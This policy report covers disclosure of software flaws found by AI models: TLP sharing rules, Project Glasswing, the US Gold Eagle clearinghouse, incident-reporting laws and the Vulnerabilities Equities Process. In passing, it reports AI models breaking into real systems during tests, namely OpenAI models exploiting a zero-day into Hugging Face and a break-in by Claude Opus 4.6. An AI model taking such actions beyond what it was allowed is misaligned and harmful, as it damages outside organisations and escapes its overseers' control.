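The TLP label on a report can determine whether a handful of analysts or every member utility sees it. A laboratory that sends the E-ISAC a working description of an unfixed flaw under TLP:AMBER has authorised the centre to pass it to its whole membership. With that many recipients, a leak is close to certain even if each is very careful. The laboratory would do better to send members a workaround and the expected date of the fix, and to share the technical details only with the vendor.

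Under CISA's guide, a utility may not show its outside cybersecurity firm a TLP:AMBER notice without the sender's permission. Small utilities are probably the most likely to depend on such firms, so the people who would apply the workaround might never see it. The sender can solve this by adding a line that lets members share the notice with their security contractors, and CISA suggests wording for it. CISA also allows a recipient to use restricted information to protect another organisation without showing that organisation the document.

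The labels are not legally binding, and they don't override freedom-of-information laws, which could matter for a city-owned utility. The US government follows the labels on information that companies share voluntarily, unless they conflict with law or policy, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024). A laboratory that needs a guarantee has to get one by contract.

### Spectre and Meltdown

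The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre caused a dispute about who was told early. Both could let a program read data it should not have been able to see. In June 2017 Google's Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM with a 90-day deadline, according to Global News. Google left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell any government, as it usually did.

The 90 days ended by late September, but the flaws stayed secret until the new year. Intel planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, according to Digital Trends. The technology site The Register broke the story on 2 January, and Intel confirmed it the next day. Reuters (2018) reported that Intel told US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, on 3 January.

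Some of Intel's customers learned of the chip flaws before the US government did. They included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by MacSurfer. Current and former US officials objected that the flaws might have affected national security (Nellis, 2018). *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws*, which reported the objections, drew on letters that companies sent to lawmakers on 22 February.

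Intel defended itself in a letter to Representative Greg Walden, saying it had seen "no indication" that malicious actors had exploited the flaws. Government Technology's *Intel Confirms Security Flaws Were Kept Quiet for Security Purposes* quotes the letter. The absence of attacks is a good reason to keep a flaw from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a coordinator, which needs time to prepare advice for operators whether or not attacks have started. The Department of Homeland Security often gives such advice, but a representative said that the department learned of these flaws from the news. The story broke a week early, before the department had begun to prepare.

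Intel had a case for telling large customers, because computer makers and cloud companies have to test a processor fix on their own machines. If Intel chose customers by their ability to protect many users, their nationality was irrelevant. Telling a government also carried the risk that it would keep the flaws for its own use. But US officials could not have known in advance that Intel would leave them out. A published rule of the kind the NTIA group had proposed in 2015 would at least have let them object before the flaws leaked.

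### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, raised the same dispute on a much larger scale. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

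The partners ran the model themselves, on their own software and on open-source code, so each was the finder of whatever flaws its scans turned up. They had no shared list of flaws. Anthropic asked them to share information and best practices with each other only "to the extent they're able". By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

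When a company scans its own product, it is both finder and vendor, so nobody has to decide whom to tell first. The question arises when a partner finds a flaw in a product that other organisations also use. Quartz (2026) reported that the original terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", but that partners had asked for confidentiality and Anthropic had written it into their agreements. Babu, who reported this on 18 May, explained that partners had wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared becoming targets for attackers.

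About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. They could now share with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press or the public. Representative Josh Gottheimer had argued in a letter against the old terms that no one "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

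Gottheimer was right about the principle. The partners' wish for confidentiality was reasonable for flaws in their own systems, since a thief could use a list of a bank's weaknesses, but it made little sense for flaws in shared code. The new list of permitted recipients includes open-source maintainers, so the old terms may have left partners unsure whether they could report a flaw even to the people able to fix it. The revised terms permit partners to share flaws but don't require it, so a bank that finds a flaw in software its competitors use may still protect itself without warning them.

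### Banks, regulators and everyone else

Financial regulators got briefings. TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, reported that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, invited Anthropic to present its findings to the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs. The board monitors risks that could spread across borders. British banks had a separate briefing in May, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The Next Web also reports that regulators had privately pressed Anthropic not to confine findings to a programme that excluded most of them.

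A regulator needs to know if many banks depend on the same vulnerable supplier, but it has little use for the details of a single flaw because it can't repair a bank's software. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey, in a letter published on 31 August, called this risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system and asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology. One reason for concern is that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Banks without access to Mythos faced that risk too. By May, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering competing products to large organisations, including European banks.

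Power and water companies waited longer. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries and acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security teams can apply for three levels of access, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

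Sector bodies also spread lessons from the project. FS-ISAC scheduled a talk for 6 August on scanning a large body of code with a small team. The speaker was the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation that had belonged to Glasswing from the start. FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026) advertised the talk as advice on method, which banks can act on without learning about anyone's unfixed flaws.

### A small circle or a wide one

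Supporters of restricted access argue that a smaller group is less likely to leak flaws or let attackers get hold of the model. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called Anthropic's limited release "responsible", according to *Policy Pulse*. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that when Anthropic loosened the terms in May, some experts feared wider access would create new risks, while hospital executives hoped to join.

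Critics object that a small group protects its own members first. *Policy Pulse* summarises an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who considered the gap between defenders with and without Mythos more important than the model's abilities. It also describes Madhavi Singh's argument that sharing information among partners while excluding their competitors may break US antitrust law. The Next Web suggests that the new sharing rules widen the gap between defenders, because partners now choose which outsiders to help. That seems too pessimistic, since an outsider warned by a partner is better off than under the old terms, although one without contacts in the programme gains nothing.

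Much of this argument conflates access to the model with knowledge of a particular flaw. Limiting who knows about an unfixed flaw has a clear benefit, because a bank that can't repair a vendor's code gains little from the details and adds to the chance of a leak. But the concern about leaks doesn't account for the harm of restricting the model itself. Customers outside Glasswing get the fixes when Microsoft or Cisco repairs its own products, but a maker of substation equipment outside the programme had to look for flaws in its code with weaker tools, and Microsoft's efforts made its customers no safer. The eight-week delay for power and water is therefore harder to defend than the secrecy about individual flaws.

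Outsiders also have to patch the flaws that insiders find. By May, according to Anthropic, a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own fixes to keep growing. An operator can handle a large release more easily if it knows the date beforehand. Sector bodies or Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse that the White House announced in July (S&P Global, 2026), could give that notice without revealing the flaws.

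The best order of notification depends on who can act on each piece of information. The people who write the fix need the technical details, and most operators need only a workaround and a date.

| Kind of finding | First notice | Second notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Maintainer | Coordinator, to alert makers of products that contain the code | The maintainer can fix the original, but its public fix exposes every product that lacks it |
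| Commercial product | Vendor | Operators, through the vendor or their sector body, with a workaround and a date | Usually only the vendor can change the code, and it often knows its customers |
| Commercial product whose vendor doesn't answer or no longer exists | Coordinator | Operators, through their sector body | A fix may never come, so operators need another way to protect themselves |
| One operator's live system | Operator | Vendor, if its product caused the weakness | The operator can close the hole at once |
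| Protocol or standard | Coordinator | All affected vendors together, and the standards body | No single party can fix it, and one vendor's early fix can expose the others |

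## Reporting to governments: the US clearinghouse and the legal deadlines

An AI laboratory that finds a flaw in grid or banking software can usually choose whether to tell a government. The main new US channel for such findings, Gold Eagle, is a voluntary clearinghouse. Several US and European laws set reporting deadlines, one of them just an hour, but they mostly apply to companies that have been attacked.

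### The order behind Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same code, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help get the fixes to users. The order provides no funding of its own, and nobody can sue if the clearinghouse fails to do any of this.

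The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), CISA and the Department of War. The Department of War takes part through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems, so here too there is a worry that the government might keep a flaw for its own use. A separate part of the order invites laboratories to give the government access to powerful models before release.

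The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it and the other departments support it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA contributes its existing disclosure programme. The Department of War's role is less visible, but it sponsors Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC and helped build the platform that receives reports.

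K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) predicts that banks will be among the first companies the clearinghouse approaches because of the Treasury's role. If so, power and water companies may have to wait longer than banks, as they did for access to Project Glasswing.

### From report to fix

Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, vendors and coordinators have discussed unfixed flaws since 2020. When the clearinghouse opened, officials and CISA described a process that goes roughly like this:

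1. A company sends its findings to Gold Eagle's intake platform, which is separate from VINCE, according to K&L Gates.
2. Software, some of it AI, looks for duplicates and helps check whether each flaw is real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. A report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains. A coordinator can then bring in the vendor.
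5. The vendor writes a fix, and the clearinghouse passes information to government agencies and infrastructure operators so that they can protect themselves.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* for VINCE is the clearest public guide to what a report should contain. The reporter gives the product and version, a technical description (with a working demonstration if possible), the conditions an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and any tools used to find the flaw. Reporters can use a pseudonym, add comments that vendors will not see, and attach one file of up to 10 MB. CERT/CC gives vendors a reporter's contact details unless the reporter objects.

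One form can cover several flaws only if they affect the same product. That is fine for a laboratory with one serious flaw in a substation controller, but it would be very slow for Anthropic's thousands of reports. CISA presents Gold Eagle as a way to handle that kind of volume. For ordinary disclosure, CISA advised reporters to keep using VINCE, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

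That advice soon needed updating, because on 17 September CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to submit it through VINCE-NT. Reports sent through the old system still reach CERT/CC. CISA said it would handle all its disclosure cases in VINCE-NT, so Gold Eagle's cases probably now open there too, but CISA's description of the clearinghouse dates from August, before the switch.

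The move to CISA weakens one reason for companies to trust the system. K&L Gates had argued that the government deliberately chose a federally funded research centre because such centres must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, but CISA now holds the reports itself. The firm had also questioned whether a report sent to a university-run platform would legally count as sharing with the federal government. There is much less doubt about this now that CISA runs the platform.

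### What the government has not explained

Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates noted that the administration had not explained how companies could take part, how it would keep their reports confidential, or how it would set priorities. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August clarified where ordinary reports should go, but much else remained unclear. The government did not name its open-source and infrastructure partners at the launch, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. In July officials told reporters that they were still building a way to send out vulnerability information without leaks. It is unclear whether operators will hear about a flaw before a fix exists. Telling them that early would greatly increase the number of people who know about the flaw.

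Neither the order nor the launch statement sets a time limit for passing a report to the vendor or for keeping a flaw secret. CERT/CC's 45-day limit would be an obvious default, but neither document mentions it. A laboratory that reports a flaw only to Gold Eagle therefore may not know when the vendor will be told. It would be safer for the laboratory to tell the vendor directly on the same day and tell the clearinghouse it has done so.

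### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who take part. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans was a more realistic goal. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, did not expect anyone to report flaws to the clearinghouse first, but thought it could help with flaws that need national coordination. That seems like the right use for it, for example to contact the makers of devices that contain a library like wolfSSL.

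Lorenc also thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated, because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at recognising real flaws. Curl's experience supports only part of this, since most of Anthropic's November findings in curl were real bugs but few were vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse might save maintainers more time by correcting severity ratings than by removing false reports. It could also catch duplicates that a single laboratory would miss, since Anthropic cannot compare its findings with OpenAI's unpublished ones.

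Even good triage needs enough analysts, and Moussouris warned that CERT/CC did not have them for a programme of this size. Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could wait weeks or months. CISA took on more of the work when it moved its cases to VINCE-NT, but it is short of staff too. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars" (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A two-month wait would use up two-thirds of a 90-day disclosure period and exceed Anthropic's new limits.

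A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris asked why they would attack more than a thousand separate projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by storing less detail about each flaw. To spot duplicate reports, it needs the product, the version and the faulty code, but usually not a working attack. Confirming a flaw is harder without one, so this approach would best suit flaws that a laboratory's reviewers have already reproduced.

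Several experts doubted the Treasury should be in charge. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and vendors had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, but neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, wanted the government to restore CISA's staff and its partnerships with infrastructure operators. He also saw no need for the government to step in when private companies were doing the work well. Existing coordination projects include Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from Chainguard. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hoped all of them could work with the clearinghouse.

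The idea with the most support was using Gold Eagle to help operators respond. Many operators do not know how a flaw affects their equipment, and the government knows much about which industries attackers are targeting. Lorenc called explaining a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". If a utility cannot update a custom-built control system, advice on other ways to reduce the danger may be the only help available.

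CISA has described Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. That partly addresses the charge of duplication but not the questions about staffing or the Treasury's role. VINCE-NT appears to be the main change since August. Moussouris had asked the government to record a baseline so that outsiders could judge whether the clearinghouse helped, but it does not seem to have published any figures for reports received, flaws fixed or time saved.

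### Laws that set a clock

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that make software or connected devices. Two other EU laws cover the organisations that run important systems. NIS2 applies to utilities, hospitals and other essential services, while the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks and other financial firms.

The US has separate reporting rules for different sectors. A broader 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), leaves the details to a CISA rule and has no force until that rule takes effect. SC Media reported that CISA planned to finalise the rule in September 2026. California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report serious incidents.

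| Law or rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response team |
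| EU NIS2 | Utilities, hospitals and other essential or important services | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report a month after that notice | National response team or regulator |
| EU DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after learning of the incident; further reports follow | Financial regulator |
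| US bank incident rule (2021) | Banks | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's federal regulator |
| NERC standard CIP-008 | Electricity companies that the standard covers | Determining that an attacker compromised a protected system, or tried to | 1 hour for a compromise; the end of the next day for an attempt | E-ISAC and CISA |
| US securities rule (2023) | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that an incident is material to investors | 4 business days | The public, through a regulatory filing |
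| CIRCIA, once CISA's final rule takes effect | Critical infrastructure companies that the rule covers | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; a suitable public authority in the urgent case |
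| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier AI | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A state AI oversight office |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Learning of a serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the 14-day deadline for the final report starts when a fix or workaround becomes available, so the report could come months after the first warning. The duties cover products already on the market as well as new ones. Manufacturers have to file through a web form, and ENISA offered no way to automate this when the system opened, according to *Policy Pulse*. A vendor therefore needs someone available to fill in the form within 24 hours, even at weekends.

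The deadlines are hard to compare by length alone because some start when a company learns of an event and others when it decides how serious the event is. A company that takes a week to decide that an incident is material can still meet a four-day deadline that starts at that decision. DORA limits this delay by also setting a 24-hour deadline that starts when the firm learns of the incident.

### A flaw that nobody has exploited

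If a model finds a flaw in a grid controller during a closed test and no attacker has used it, very little in the table would require anyone to tell a government. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the controller's manufacturer has no reporting duty until it learns that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and the Act's preamble excludes flaws found in good-faith testing. When ENISA's reporting system opened, it accepted only mandatory reports, so a manufacturer could not use it to report such a flaw voluntarily.

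The utility has suffered no incident, so NIS2 and the US rules do not apply to it either. NERC's standard also covers failed attacks, but a test on a laboratory's own copy of the software is not an attack on the utility. The AI laws do apply to the laboratory, but they concern harm or loss of control, so finding a software flaw is not by itself a reportable incident. California, for example, defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

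It is harder to classify a test that ends in a real break-in. In July, OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day on their way into Hugging Face's systems, but a model trying to complete a test may not count as a "malicious actor" under the Cyber Resilience Act. If this happened today, the vendor would have to decide whether to report it within 24 hours of learning about it, and reporting would be the safer choice. California's law might not require a report at all if nobody died or was hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, since developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. None of these deadlines would have revealed the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 sooner, because each starts only once a company knows of the incident.

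A few laws apply before anyone exploits a flaw. China requires vendors to report flaws to its government within 48 hours. NIS2 can require a service to tell its customers how to protect themselves against a significant threat, which could include an unexploited flaw. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and to report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it. An AI laboratory would have that duty for components of its own products, but not for everything its models test.

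In the United States and Europe, then, a flaw found only in a laboratory generally triggers few legal duties. While the flaw is secret, the timing of disclosure depends mostly on the finder's own policy. Requiring laboratories to report every unexploited flaw to a government within 24 hours would be a poor solution, because it would create more copies of the details of unfixed flaws and overwhelm the recipients. There is a better case for requiring laboratories to tell the vendor promptly about confirmed, severe flaws in infrastructure software, because the vendor can act on the report and current law rarely compels laboratories to send it.

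### Legal protection for companies that share

A company also has to consider whether its report could be used against it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. A bank that reports a weakness in its own payment system creates a record of when it knew about the flaw. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might be especially reluctant to report flaws with no fix.

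The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares its initials with the agency CISA. It protects companies that meet its conditions from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats and defences with the government or other companies. Competitors can share such information without breaking antitrust law, the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and the company does not lose legal privilege by handing it over. The law's definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so a flaw that a model finds can qualify even if nobody has exploited it. The antitrust protection could ease Madhavi Singh's concern about Project Glasswing.

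The protection is not automatic, and K&L Gates advises companies to check whether they must send a report through a particular government process to qualify. It also suggests considering the federal Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which limits how regulators can use what a company submits. Neither protects researchers from legal action over how they found the flaw. They rely instead on a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but any administration can change that policy, and it does not prevent private lawsuits or state charges.

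The order that created the clearinghouse also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. A laboratory whose model accidentally breaks into a real system is in a very different position from someone who commits a deliberate crime, but its lawyers may still want to review a report before anyone sends it. The affected organisation should not have to wait for that review to learn what happened.

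Congress let the 2015 law lapse on 30 September 2025 and has since kept it going through short extensions, with some further gaps. The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill, runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of 2 November, the House of Representatives had included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech. The law was still due to expire on 11 December as of 23 November (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*), and no renewal seems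 to have passed by 5 December.

Accounts differ on how much a lapse would matter. At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior White House official told reporters that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during a year of short extensions, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Both could be right. Companies that already share may continue, but Gold Eagle needs companies that have never sent the government an unfixed flaw, and their lawyers are the most likely to object.

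If the law lapsed, reporting a flaw would still be legal, and a laboratory could still warn a vendor in the usual way. The law continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, so a bank or laboratory with a report ready for Gold Eagle has good reason to send it before 11 December.

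## What a government may do with an unfixed flaw: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government agency that learns of a flaw before a fix exists can tell the vendor, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's computers. In the United States, agencies make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of the agencies involved. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied the report and revealed the process to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per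 First-Ever Report*, agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013, and only the NSA was reviewing flaws, internally.

The White House published the current charter in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017).

### The charter, step by step

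A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. It also excludes badly configured devices, misuse of a device's normal features, and devices built with no security features. That last exclusion matters for infrastructure because many older industrial controllers execute any command they receive. If an agency finds such a controller in a water plant, the charter does not count its lack of security as a "vulnerability", even if knowing about it would be very useful to an attacker.

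Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. Defense includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Energy can represent the grid and Treasury can represent banks. The Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the security of water systems, has no permanent seat, but it and other agencies can join when a flaw affects them. Utilities, vendors and AI laboratories have no seat.

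| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The agency that has the flaw submits it, recommending disclosure or secrecy | As soon as practicable |
| The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies with an interest in the flaw agree or object | 5 business days |
| If they disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus | 7 business days |
| If that fails, the board votes | At its monthly meeting, or sooner |
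| An agency that lost the vote can appeal to the National Security Council | None |
| If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor | 7 business days, when possible |

If all the agencies agree to disclose a flaw, the vendor should be told within 13 business days of the submission. If they disagree, the process can take about two months even without an appeal, because it can involve 20 business days plus up to a month's wait for the board. By then, Anthropic's new disclosure limits of 30 and 45 days would have passed, and the vendor would only be starting on a fix.

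The charter lists four groups of considerations for the board to weigh.

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a fix.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: what the flaw is worth to the government, and whether it has another way to get the same result.
- Commerce: how the government's relations with industry would suffer if companies learned that it had known.
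- International partnerships: the same question about other countries.

The charter does not give these considerations weights, but its stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity, including critical infrastructure, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. One of the defensive questions could still favor keeping infrastructure flaws secret. The board has to ask whether enough users would install a fix to outweigh the harm of showing attackers where the flaw is. For browsers, the answer is nearly always yes because they update themselves. If the flaw is in a substation controller that is updated once a year, an agency that wanted to keep it secret could argue that disclosure would do more harm than good. A better response would be to warn operators privately and give them a workaround.

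Besides full disclosure and full secrecy, the charter lets the board send advice on protection to selected organisations without revealing the flaw, tell allied governments about the flaw in a classified message, limit how US agencies use it, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has withheld, until someone discloses or fixes it. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a withheld flaw, the agencies have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

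Some flaws never reach the board. Agreements with companies or foreign governments can restrict what the government may disclose, and Zero Day explains that this exempts flaws an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. Agencies must tell the board's chair about the flaws they exclude. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. The bureau then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

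### The only published figures

Since 2019, *Title 50* of the U.S. Code has required ODNI to send Congress a classified annual report on the process, with an unclassified appendix. The appendix must give the number of flaws disclosed to vendors or the public and the number of those known to be fixed. A 2022 amendment required ODNI to publish the appendix. ODNI appears to have published only one, for fiscal year 2023.

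According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had earlier decided to withhold the other ten. ODNI could not report how many of these flaws vendors had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This seems inconsistent with the charter, under which the agency that discloses a flaw is expected to follow up with the vendor.

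The appendix does not give the number of flaws the government kept. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply about 32 submissions and three flaws kept. But the board also released ten older flaws that year, more than three years' worth of kept flaws at that rate. Either the government had built up a stock of flaws over many years or it keeps more than 10% of those it reviews. These figures exclude flaws that agencies exempted from review.

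The process was also built to handle far fewer flaws than AI finds. Anthropic has sent 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers, about 130 times the number of disclosures the government made for 2023. The review board meets monthly, so it could not discuss even a tenth of them.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zero Day that outsiders still cannot see how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who doubted Gold Eagle's staffing, questioned whether the board can judge the risk. She used to work at Microsoft and said even a vendor struggles to work out how many other companies have built its code into banking machines or infrastructure components. The government would find this harder, so it could easily conclude that a flaw in an obscure library threatens few people even if the library is inside half the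 country's grid controllers.

### When a laboratory reports a flaw

The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, a phrase broad enough to include a report from a company. The earlier 2010 policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released in redacted form, explicitly covered flaws that the private sector had disclosed to agencies. So a laboratory cannot assume that its report is exempt just because it found the flaw itself.

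Two provisions make it unlikely that an ordinary report to CISA would go before the board. A flaw that the laboratory has already reported to the vendor counts as publicly known, so it does not qualify for review. The charter also exempts flaws that come from security researchers or from the response to an attack and are "intended to be disclosed in a rapid fashion". CISA's disclosure programme exists to get such reports to vendors, but the charter does not define "rapid" or specify whose intention counts.

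It is less certain that the exemption covers reports sent to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. Gold Eagle did not exist in 2017, and the order that created it does not mention the VEP. Gold Eagle is supposed to get flaws fixed, so the exemption ought to apply. But the NSA both takes part in Gold Eagle and runs the VEP's secretariat, and no public rule prevents it from proposing that the government withhold a flaw the vendor does not know about.

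The laboratory can settle most of this itself by telling the vendor no later than it tells the government. The flaw then falls outside the process, and the government can no longer stop the vendor from starting a fix. But the charter does not forbid agencies from using flaws that vendors already know about. An intelligence agency could exploit one during the embargo and then until operators install the fix, which may take months in a power station.

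The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection because it lets agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, mainly defending computer systems and dealing with certain serious threats and crimes. Using a reported flaw to break into a foreign ministry does not obviously fit any of these purposes. A laboratory could also ask for a written promise that the government will use its reports only for defence. US agencies already make that promise to researchers who report flaws in the agencies' own websites.

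### When the government runs the model

The government may also find flaws itself while testing a laboratory's model. Executive Order 14409, the order behind Gold Eagle, also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, has the director of the NSA decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

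Suppose an agency tests such a model on real software and finds a zero-day in a product that utilities use. The government has discovered a flaw that the vendor does not know about, so on a plain reading of the charter the agency should submit it for review. It is not known whether agencies read the charter that way. The order sets no rule for flaws found during testing, and *Policy Pulse* called the question of where they go "an open policy question with no public answer". The same newsletter reported in June that the Office of the National Cyber Director was working on a disclosure framework for sensitive findings by AI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

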